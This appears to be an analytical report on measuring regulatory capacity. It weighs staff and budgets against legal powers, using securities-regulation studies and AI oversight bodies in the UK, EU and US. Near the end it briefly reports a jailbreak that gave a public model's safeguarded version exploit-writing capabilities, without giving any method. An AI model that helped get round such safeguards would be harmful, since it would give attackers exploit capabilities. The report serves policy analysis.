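# Legal Authority and Headcount as Measures of Regulatory Capacity

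## What regulators have: people, money and legal powers

Regulatory capacity is a public body's ability to find out what firms do and to change it. Regulators of banks, factories and power stations have built theirs up over decades. Since late 2023, governments have also set up bodies to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Two of these bodies have nearly opposite strengths. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year, and it tests leading models before their release. However, it has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies choose to submit (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The European Union's AI Office has had the power to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, but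 the unit that would evaluate them had 36 staff when that power took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The British body has more capacity when measured by the number of experts, but the European one has more when measured by the text of the law. Experts are part of a body's resources, meaning its staff and budget together. Headcount is the number of staff alone, either in total or on a stated function. Legal authority, or powers for short, is what the law lets a body require of a firm without the firm's consent.

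### The five powers

A regulator's five main powers over a firm are to license it, inspect it, compel information from it, halt its operations and penalize it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for a supervisor of advanced AI, discussed much the same powers. Their use is easiest to see in the nuclear power industry, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in some detail how it uses them.

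The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* defines a licence as a legal document by which a regulator authorizes a firm to build an installation and carry out specified activities there. Licensing is desk work for the official, who reads what the applicant and its vendor have submitted, adds what the regulator has gathered for itself, and decides whether the whole meets the requirements. IAEA standards call for this review before authorization and again over the lifetime of the facility, at a depth that matches the radiation risk. The firm must supply the information and wait for a decision. If it refuses to supply the information, it gets no licence and may not operate. Regulators can also revoke a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives the example of EU banks, whose supervisors can withdraw authorization under certain conditions.

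The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant and had about 150 of them in 2022, including those at fuel facilities and construction sites. The NRC says that on a given day an inspector reads the control-room logbook, watches operators at work, observes a test or a repair, and asks employees whether anything worries them. An inspector may not stay at one plant for more than seven years. A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the firm to provide an office (the suggested size is 250 square feet) and to give the inspector "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of a regular employee. A firm that refuses access breaks that rule, and when the NRC judges how serious a violation is, it considers, among other things, whether the violation could impair its ability to regulate.

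For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a plant inspection is running tests on the model itself. Some governments do this through voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may withdraw. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, covering major new models before and after release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). While the agreement holds, a government engineer with voluntary access may do the same work as one with a legal right of entry, but if the developer refuses access, only the engineer with the legal right can still insist on it.

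Officials can compel information without visiting the firm, by writing to it, naming the documents they want and setting a deadline. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request under the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that the AI Office enforces, must also state its legal basis and purpose, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider of a general-purpose model then has to produce the documents. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model. The NRC has a similar power, the "demand for information", which it lists alongside its fines and orders. In both cases officials see only what the firm has written down, and need enough expertise to notice when something is missing.

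The power to halt operations goes unused on most days. To exercise it, the NRC issues an order that modifies, suspends or revokes a licence, or that requires the firm to stop a given practice. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Overview*, a public health or safety issue is sufficient grounds for an order, even if the NRC has not found a violation. The order normally takes effect only after the firm has had 30 days to request a hearing, unless the NRC decides that public health, safety or interest requires faster action. A firm that ignored the order would commit a further violation and could face criminal prosecution as well as a fine. For AI, the equivalent is an order to withdraw or recall a model or to restrict access to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that in some circumstances EU authorities must ensure the withdrawal themselves, which can mean asking third parties to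 cut off the interfaces through which customers reach the system.

An NRC official assigns each violation one of four severity levels, based on its actual and potential consequences and whether anyone acted wilfully. The NRC normally records low-grade violations, which are the great majority, in an inspection report without issuing a formal notice, though the firm must still correct them. For a serious violation, the NRC sends a written notice and a proposed fine. Unless the agency exercises discretion, the fine is zero, a base amount or twice the base. The firm has 30 days to pay or contest it. If the firm contests the fine, the NRC may reduce it or impose it by order, and the firm may then ask for a hearing and afterwards go to the court of appeals.

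A body that holds most or all of these powers over an industry is an empowered regulator. The NRC is a clear example. An AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI but has no enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (a sample that excludes the United States and China). They found that eleven had some body for evaluating AI, and only the EU's could act on its findings. Some advocates prefer to keep testing voluntary. Brookings recommended this approach for the United States, modeled on the government's facial-recognition tests, to which developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms since 2017.

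### Powers on paper, powers in use, and results

A regulator's powers on paper are those the law grants it, its powers in use are those it has exercised, and its results are changes in what firms do. These are easy to confuse, and the first weeks of EU enforcement show how much they can differ.

From 2 August 2026, the AI Office had the legal power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine their providers. It first used these powers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. It sent letters titled "Simple request for information", which is the mildest tool it has. One set asked about safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, according to The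 New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman said the rules had already forced providers to hand over information. The spokesman would give no details, so outsiders cannot yet check the results.

The number of enforcement actions is not a reliable measure of a regulator's effectiveness. A regulator that fines nobody may oversee an industry that follows the rules, or it may have stopped looking for violations. Regulators can also sometimes get results without legal powers, since a firm may fix a flaw because a competent tester pointed it out.

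### How budgets and statutes mislead

A regulator's budget usually covers more than oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute tests companies' models, but it also does its own research and funds more than £15 million in grants to outside scientists. Some of the grant money comes from partners. The institute announced that, with their help, its Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended, reached £27 million in February 2026. A budget can also understate a regulator's resources. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which another regulator with the same £66 million might lack.

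American budgets are even harder to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, a guide to agencies' roles in AI, puts the 2023 budget of the bureau that controls exports of sensitive technology at $191 million, including $87.8 million for enforcement and $74.6 million for the division that evaluates licence applications. Advanced chips are only one of the many goods the bureau polices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, requested about $1.5 billion for 2025, of which $82.7 million (under 6 percent) was for the safety institute. It also houses a programme to fund the domestic semiconductor industry, with a request of $6.1 billion. That programme promotes industry, so counting it as oversight would greatly overstate the total. These 2025 figures are also requests, not appropriations. The safety institute's successor,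 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Headcounts also depend on which staff are counted. The New Indian Express gives the EU AI Office about 125 staff, more than three times the 36 in its evaluation unit, and either figure can correctly be given as the number of people working there on AI.

A regulator's powers can also be weaker in practice than they appear in the statute. A firm can contest an order before the regulator and then in court, so a power that looks immediate may be delayed or weakened. Politicians can restrain a regulator without changing the law, and EU lawmakers and officials openly doubt whether Brussels is willing to confront AI companies that are mostly American. Another government can also obstruct a regulator. After US export control orders, the EU waited months to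 test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again.

Some laws prohibit conduct without giving anyone the job of detecting breaches. Schwab and colleagues found 39 absolute prohibitions in their sample, 27 of which named no means of detection. They also found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, but only six were in binding law, so counting provisions would badly overstate what these governments can require. Looking only at binding law can also understate a government's influence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, a document with no legal force may influence firms more than a statute that nobody applies.

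### Why the measure matters

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI often have to choose between governance and technical safety research when they give money or pick a career. One consideration is how neglected each field is, meaning how few resources it already has, because this indicates how much an extra person or pound would achieve. For example, the first inspector in an uninspected industry will probably find more than the thousandth. To judge how neglected AI governance is, they compare AI bodies with the regulators of other hazardous industries, and the answer depends on whether they compare staff or legal powers. The UK institute has at least two thirds as many technical staff as the NRC has resident inspectors, so by headcount governance looks thinly staffed but not abandoned. However, the institute has none of the five legal powers, all of which the NRC has. This may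 mean that nearly everything remains to be done, or that an extra expert would achieve little because companies don't have to read the institute's reports.

There are three views on how to measure regulatory capacity. Under the resource view, capacity is measured by staff and budgets, because legal powers go unused without people to apply them. Under the authority view, legal powers matter most, because firms can ignore experts they have no duty to obey. Under the conduct view, capacity is measured by what firms change, and a body gets credit for those changes whether or not it could have ordered them. The disagreement is about whether staff and powers can substitute for each other, whether AI institutes can fairly be compared with regulators that have legal powers, and how resources and authority should count in judging whether AI governance is neglected.

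## The case for counting staff and budgets

A legal power has no effect until an official uses it. Staff have to read a firm's filings, notice what is missing, write to demand it, follow up and, if the firm resists, spend months on the case with lawyers. An agency that can't pay for enough hours of this work must leave some of its powers unused, however broad its statute. The resource view therefore treats staff and budget as a limit on how much an agency can regulate in a year.

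Staff and budgets are also easy to count. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, found that in 2005 Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million inhabitants and Spain had 8.5. Researchers can make the same count in other countries and repeat it every year to see whether a government is expanding or shrinking its regulator. Legal powers have no common unit, so anyone who wants to compare them must first decide whether a power to fine counts as much as a power to prosecute, and whether independence from the finance ministry is a power.

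A larger staff can also do different work. Jackson and Roe, law professors at Harvard, write that with more money a securities regulator can watch the market for misconduct, investigate individual firms, bring cases and write better rules. An agency with few trained people tends to write simple, rigid rules and enforce them only occasionally, because it takes expertise to tailor rules to different kinds of firm. Informal supervision takes expertise too. British and Japanese regulators have often relied on a quiet word or on guidance, which only works if the official giving it knows the business well.

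On this view, a regulator with weak powers and a large staff may still do well. Jackson and Roe argue that a well-funded agency can make good use of whatever sanctions it has, and that a large budget is a sign that politicians want the rules enforced. They think wide authority is little use to an agency with a tiny budget. Their evidence comes from a dispute about why some countries have larger stock markets than others.

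### An index of legal powers

Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer opened the dispute with *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006). They compared two ways of protecting investors. Under private enforcement, the law makes companies disclose information and lets investors sue when it is false. Under public enforcement, a government regulator polices the companies.

To measure public enforcement in 49 countries, the three economists gave each country's regulator five scores, for its characteristics (such as its independence from the executive), its power to make rules, its power to investigate, its power to issue orders, and the criminal sanctions available. The index is the average of these scores and runs from 0 for Japan to 0.90 for the United States and Australia. It does not depend on how many people work for the regulator or how often it has used these powers.

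Measured this way, public enforcement appeared to matter little. Countries with higher scores tended to have more valuable stock markets and more initial public offerings (companies' first sales of shares to the public), but they did not reliably have more trading or more listed firms. The three economists concluded that public enforcement "plays a modest role at best" and that poor countries were unlikely to build up their markets by relying on it. Disclosure rules, and rules that made it easier for investors to win damages, were much more closely linked to market development. The World Bank adopted the conclusion in its advice to governments. Jackson and Roe found the conclusion puzzling because the 2006 paper also reported that public enforcement had a large economic effect on two of the outcomes it studied.

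The economists had looked at staff and wrote that the logarithm of the number of employees was not significant. But they published no figures, and Jackson and Roe saw no indication that the economists had divided the number of employees by population. Without that step, a thinly spread regulator in a large country can look stronger than a well-staffed one in a small country.

### Staff and budgets in place of the index

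Jackson and Roe used the same method but replaced the index with the securities regulator's staff per million people and its budget per billion dollars of GDP. Most of the figures are for 2005 and come from a yearbook of financial supervisors.

Many countries have a single regulator for banks, insurers and securities markets, so the two professors had to work out how many of its staff dealt with securities. They built three samples. The smallest leaves out these combined regulators and has staffing figures for 30 countries and budgets for 26. The middle one adds combined regulators whose reports make the division possible, and covers 38 countries for staff and 34 for budgets. For the largest, which covers 53 countries for staff and 46 for budgets, they estimated the securities share from the typical ratio elsewhere. They rely mainly on the middle sample because the largest involves the most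 guesswork.

The new measures rank countries quite differently from the index. France scores 0.77 for legal powers, well above the average of 0.52, but its regulator's budget was about $29,000 per billion dollars of GDP, roughly a third of the average. The Netherlands scores slightly below average for powers, but its regulator's budget was about $131,000 per billion dollars of GDP, well above average.

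Jackson and Roe then tested both measures against the four market outcomes from the 2006 paper: the total value of listed shares, trading volume and initial public offerings, each relative to GDP, and the number of listed domestic firms relative to population. They controlled for income per head, the efficiency of the courts and the rights of shareholders. To compare the measures directly, they paired the index of powers with staff in one set of regressions and with budgets in another. Each coefficient in the table below therefore describes how a measure relates to the market among countries that are alike on the other measure. The percentages in brackets are significance levels. Coefficients without a percentage were not significant even at the 10 percent level.

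| Market outcome | Staff | Powers, alongside staff | Budget | Powers, alongside budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of listed shares | 0.011 (5%) | 0.38 | 0.0012 (5%) | 0.50 (5%) |
| Trading volume | 1.60 (5%) | 33.93 | 0.20 (5%) | 47.72 |
| Listed domestic firms | 0.036 (1%) | 0.13 | 0.0028 | 0.85 |
| Initial public offerings | 0.14 (1%) | −0.43 | 0.0084 (10%) | 1.97 |

The staff or budget measure is significant in seven of the eight comparisons, and the index of powers in one. Their coefficients are not directly comparable, because one unit of staff is one official per million people, while one unit of the index is the full range from no powers to all the powers it covers. In the first row, ten more officials per million people are associated with a stock market that is larger by about 11 percent of GDP.

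For initial public offerings, the index of legal powers has a coefficient of 3.72, significant at the 5 percent level, when it is the only measure of enforcement, but the coefficient turns slightly negative once staff is added. For the value of listed shares, the coefficient on powers does not fall when resources are added. It is 0.34 alone, 0.38 alongside staff, and 0.50 alongside budgets, where it becomes significant. By these estimates, a country one standard deviation higher on the index has a market larger by about 8 percent of GDP, the same difference associated with seven or eight extra officials per million people. The median country in the middle sample had only eight per million in total. The regressions with staff cover 33 countries and those with budgets cover 29, samples small enough that a coefficient can easily miss significance. Jackson and Roe can fairly claim that resources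 predict market size better than the index does, but these regressions do not show that powers make no difference.

The result held in regressions that added private enforcement and used market figures for 2004. Staff was significant in 19 of 20 regressions and budgets in all 20. A one-standard-deviation increase in the budget was associated with a near doubling of the average country's stock market value. The same increase in disclosure rules was associated with a rise of less than 20 percent, and rules on liability to investors had little effect or an effect opposite to the one expected.

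Jackson and Roe also compared the index of powers with another prominent index. Djankov and colleagues (2008) had scored countries on whether the law provides fines or prison for the people behind a particular kind of self-dealing transaction. If both indices captured the strength of public enforcement, countries should score similarly on them, but the United States scores 0.90 on the older index and 0 on the newer, while Austria scores 0.17 and 1. The correlation between the indices is close to zero. Jackson and Roe report it as −0.11 in their text, but their table shows −0.03, and −0.11 is the figure for a neighbouring pair of variables. Staff and budgets, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.69 in the middle sample.

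This result is a problem for scoring regulators by their statutes, since the choice of index can determine which country is rated strict. It does less to undermine the idea that powers matter, because the newer index covers the punishment of a single kind of transaction, while the older one covers a regulator's general authority. A country may well be severe in one respect and lax in the other.

### Objections to the securities evidence

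Regulators may be large because their markets are large. One reader of Jackson and Roe compared securities regulators to the bureaus that register motor vehicles. As more people drive, the bureaus collect more fees and hire more clerks, but hiring clerks doesn't make anyone drive more. Jackson and Roe reply that many regulators do not depend on fees, and that politicians usually set the budget. They add that funding tends to rise after trouble. Congress cut the funding of the US Securities and Exchange Commission during the boom of the 1990s and raised it after the Enron accounting scandal.

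They do not claim to have settled the matter, and they believe that causation runs both ways. To isolate the effect of regulators on markets, they used an instrument, a factor that should influence the market only through the regulator. They chose the size of the economy, because large countries need fewer regulators per head. Resources were significant in six of eight such regressions, but the instrument was weak by the usual tests, and a large economy may need a large stock market whatever its regulator does. The comparison between staff and powers also uses average market figures for 1996 to 2000 but staffing figures for 2005. Unless staffing had barely changed in the meantime, the comparison is weak evidence of what regulators did for markets.

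A few outliers also strongly influence the results. Luxembourg had 315 securities regulators per million people and Hong Kong had about 60, against a median of eight, but both are financial centres with very large markets. Nigeria's reported regulatory budget, relative to the size of its economy, was four times that of the United States. Jackson and Roe suspect a misplaced decimal point, corruption or widespread sinecures. When they used a technique that reduces the weight of outliers or drops them, staff was significant in only eight of 20 regressions and budgets in 11. Staff also had the wrong sign in several of the regressions on trading volume. A milder correction, which pulls in extreme values without discarding them, left budgets significant in 19 of 20.

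They reply that Hong Kong's figure is accurate and that securities lawyers describe its regulator as one of the toughest in the world, so they see no good reason to exclude it. When they removed Nigeria alone, the results for resources became stronger. With both countries removed, resources did about as well as disclosure rules. This is a reasonable defence of the budget measure. The case for headcount is weaker, since more than half of its significant results disappear under the stricter technique.

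Resources also did not predict some outcomes that a good regulator might be expected to improve. Countries whose regulators had more staff and money did not have more widely dispersed share ownership or more efficient and stable markets. Jackson and Roe found no strong link between resources and companies' cost of raising capital, although they cite earlier work by Hail and Leuz (2006) that found a link between that cost and the index of powers.

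Another objection is that a bad index of powers cannot show that powers are unimportant. Jackson and Roe agree that the index is bad. Among other flaws, they point out that it gives a regulator more points for being independent, like the SEC, than for belonging to a combined supervisor, as in Britain at the time, although experts disagree about which arrangement works better. Their deeper complaint is that regulators often don't use their powers. Many that are allowed to refer cases to criminal prosecutors don't do so, and research on insider trading by Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002) suggests that what matters is whether a regulator punishes offenders.

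That reply shows that a regulator's legal powers are a poor guide to the powers it uses, but a regulator still needs a power before it can use it. Jackson and Roe rely on this point when they explain that investors can't protect themselves by suing because private parties cannot revoke a licence or send anyone to prison. The data also include almost no regulators without powers, since only Japan scores zero among the 49 countries on the index. The study can show that staff and money matter among regulators that already have some legal authority, but it provides almost no evidence about a large staff with none. Experiments in which a government changes inspections or penalties separately are better suited to that question.

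Staff figures also have faults, which Jackson and Roe acknowledge. A government can fill a regulator with political appointees who do little. American and British regulators had similar resources, but the Americans punished far more. A small agency that chooses its cases well and imposes severe penalties may deter more misconduct than a large one. Jackson and Roe considered counting fines and prosecutions instead but decided against it, because many countries don't publish that data and because a regulator that deters misconduct well may have few offenders to punish.

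### Later work on the dispute

Howell Jackson returned to the subject with Jeffery Zhang, a law professor at Michigan, in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They accept that comparing many countries at one moment is a poor way to establish causes. But later researchers with better data and methods, they write, have established that enforcement affects markets rather than the other way around. They cite several studies that found real effects on markets from the SEC's enforcement actions and its allocation of resources. They also report that, on balance, later studies link public enforcement to the cost of capital and to the accuracy of the information investors receive.

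This answers much of the worry about causation, though Jackson is judging a dispute in which he took part. The new evidence makes it hard to maintain the 2006 position that public enforcement has negligible effects, but it leaves open how much of the effect is due to staff. When the SEC brings an enforcement action, its lawyers are using a legal power, so a study of how markets respond measures the combined effect of staff and powers.

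Jackson and Zhang are more cautious about cryptocurrencies, where the early studies point to no clear policy. A coin's price may fall after the authorities act because they harmed a legitimate business or because they stopped a fraud that was propping the price up. Researchers who study ordinary securities regulation have an accepted outcome to measure, because one purpose of the regulator is to make people willing to invest. Oversight of frontier models has no agreed equivalent, so nobody can yet run Jackson and Roe's test on AI regulators.

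### What the EU AI Office may demand

The European Union's AI Office shows how a regulator's powers can grow much faster than its staff. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which legally holds the powers. The law could give the Commission new powers immediately, but the Office has to recruit the people to use them.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the technical and safety documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The AI Office may talk to the provider before the Commission sends a request. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate the model itself to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers the most capable models may pose. According to the European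 Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it can use Article 93 to request that a provider take measures to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined, as can a provider that refuses information or access to its model. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any firm with a turnover above €500 million. Before imposing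 a fine, the Commission must find that the firm acted intentionally or negligently.

Of the five powers, the Office can therefore compel information, halt the supply of a model and penalize its provider. It does not license models. A provider developing one of the most advanced models must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for permission. The Office's power to inspect is partial. Mondaq explains that officials may enter premises and interview people when they investigate certain AI systems, including those that a provider builds on its own model. For the model itself, the Office relies on an evaluation under Article 92 instead of a visit.

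### The first information requests

The Office's letters of August 2026 were binding, although their title, "Simple request for information", does not make that clear. For the AI systems just mentioned, the Office can send a "simple" request that the recipient may ignore, although an incorrect or misleading reply risks a fine. The August letters went to providers of general-purpose models, which come under Article 91. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the provider "shall supply the information requested", with no separate category of request that it may decline. Article 101 provides fines for failing to comply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the European Parliament beforehand that requests would become mandatory in August.

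The letters were more likely sent on 24 August than on 29 August, the other reported date. Mätzler, who gives the earlier date, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and saw the Office's supervision at first hand. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. She then wrote about the requests on LinkedIn at the weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. The simplest explanation is that the Office sent the letters on the Monday and Mondaq took its date from the public announcement.

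Boursorama describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. Mondaq expected more requests and model evaluations to follow, and reported no fine or order. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

### How many people do the work

Besides the 36 people in the evaluation unit and the 125 in the whole Office, published figures include 38, over 40 and more than 140. Some time before August 2026, Virkkunen told the Parliament in a reply that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, and that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The figure of 36, which also appears in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers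 on Sunday*, dates from the last week of July and probably describes the same unit. A few departures or a different rule about whom to count would explain the gap between 36 and over 40.

On 31 July, AP reported that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 more people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. If all 38 were new, the Office would have nearly 180 staff, and the evaluation unit might have doubled to 74. However, the October count of about 125 is lower than Virkkunen's figure, so it does not appear to include 38 new arrivals, though they may not have started work by then. Alternatively, AP's 38 may largely be the existing unit, since AP also wrote that the EU was rolling out a new team and the number is so close to 36. Without a breakdown from the Commission, about 40 is the safest estimate of the people who examine frontier models.

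Calls for more staff also need to be compared with the right headcount. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. This target covers only supervision of these models, and the unit that evaluates the most advanced of them would have to grow about fourfold to reach it, even though 160 would be a modest increase on the 140 people in the whole Office. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had already warned the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources did not appear to match its tasks.

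Staff and budgets matter because every request creates work for the Office as well as for the company. Somebody has to read each reply to the August letters, judge whether it is complete and decide what to ask next. Evaluating a frontier model takes far more expert time. The Commission can ease the staff shortage by bringing in outside specialists, if it has the budget to pay them. It would also need lawyers and engineers for any order a provider contested. With about 40 people, the Office will probably have to limit itself to a few cases, and a larger maximum fine would not change that.

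The Commission's own account gives the resource view some support. The Commission calls technical discussions with providers its first tool of choice, and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" because these discussions will continue. They had begun a year earlier, when providers already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Much of the daily work was therefore the same before and after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and how much of it the Office could do depended on how many qualified people it had.

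The argument for counting staff and budgets does not extend to access to models. Doubling the number of evaluators would not have helped the Office during the months it waited to test Anthropic's Mythos.

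## The case for putting legal powers first

On the authority view, the right to insist on access to a model separates a regulator from a research group. A firm must obey a regulator, but it may dispute or ignore a research group's findings, however many scientists the group has.

Developers often welcome outside testing, because experts who examine a model may find flaws that its maker missed, and a clean result is good publicity. But a company has most reason to limit or end the testers' access when a test would delay a launch or expose something it would prefer to keep quiet. Testing that depends on the developer's consent is therefore least dependable when the public has most reason to want it.

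Supporters of this view can accept that staff matter but argue that authority is harder to obtain. A body with legal powers can recruit experts, or its legislature can let it charge firms for the experts' time, but a body that has only experts must wait for a legislature to grant it powers. A power can also work with very few staff, because firms that expect an order may change their behavior before the regulator issues one.

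Events at the US Commerce Department in 2026 supported both sides of this argument. One office had the government's best-known experts on frontier models, but the department stopped two such models using a law that a different office administered.

### A testing centre without powers

The experts worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, gives the developers feedback, and evaluates foreign models. In theory it also coordinates federal agencies on AI risks. No statute sets out these duties, and Transformer points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government has to listen to CAISI.

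CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff, which would mean CAISI has a few dozen people. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, apparently because it leaves out the loan.

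CAISI's staff have a strong reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. But the administration could overrule or sideline the centre at will. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director.

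A lack of powers does not fully explain CAISI's weakness. The British institute cannot compel developers to do anything either, yet the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by CAISI.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public, as Gold explains in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The letter counted use by a foreign national anywhere in the world as a transfer, including use by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

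The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain customers in China. The letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that they do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence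 applications (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

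Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and future releases.

This is the best American evidence for the authority view. CAISI could have tested Mythos for years and still had no power to make Anthropic withdraw it. By contrast, one letter took two of the world's most advanced models off the market and led their developer to negotiate over future ones.

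The letter may also have influenced a competitor. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The government had no clear power to insist. An executive order of 2 June had called for a framework under which developers could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

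If he is right, using a power once made a voluntary scheme harder to refuse. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. It called the limited release a short-term step towards broader availability, and said it did not want this kind of government review to become the long-term default.

### How much the testers counted

CAISI had some part in the June decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the outcome. It describes a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic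 to restore access.

Kessler gave Congress a different impression. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

Both accounts could be true, since officials can commission a test and then decide mainly for other reasons. Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, while Kessler was defending his own department. CAISI's test results would help settle the matter, but the administration had stopped it from publishing them.

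The bureau also had much more money than CAISI, the centre whose expertise it cited. It had $122 million to enforce controls on goods of all kinds, about eight times CAISI's entire funding, and was asking Congress for $301 million. But a larger bureau would not by itself have understood Mythos any better, since Kessler placed the job of assessment outside the bureau.

### The government's reasons

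According to Gold, the administration said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a method of bypassing a model's safeguards) that gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Those capabilities included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would benefit. The administration also said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when it learned of the problem.

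These reasons are substantial. Mayer Brown, a law firm that doubts much of the legal theory behind the order, accepts that the public record provides a factual basis for the finding of an unacceptable risk. There was also a case for acting quickly and in secret. If a bypass works, every day of delay gives an attacker time to use it, and a detailed public explanation might teach others how.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

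### Was it an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, because the regulation names particular countries but the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

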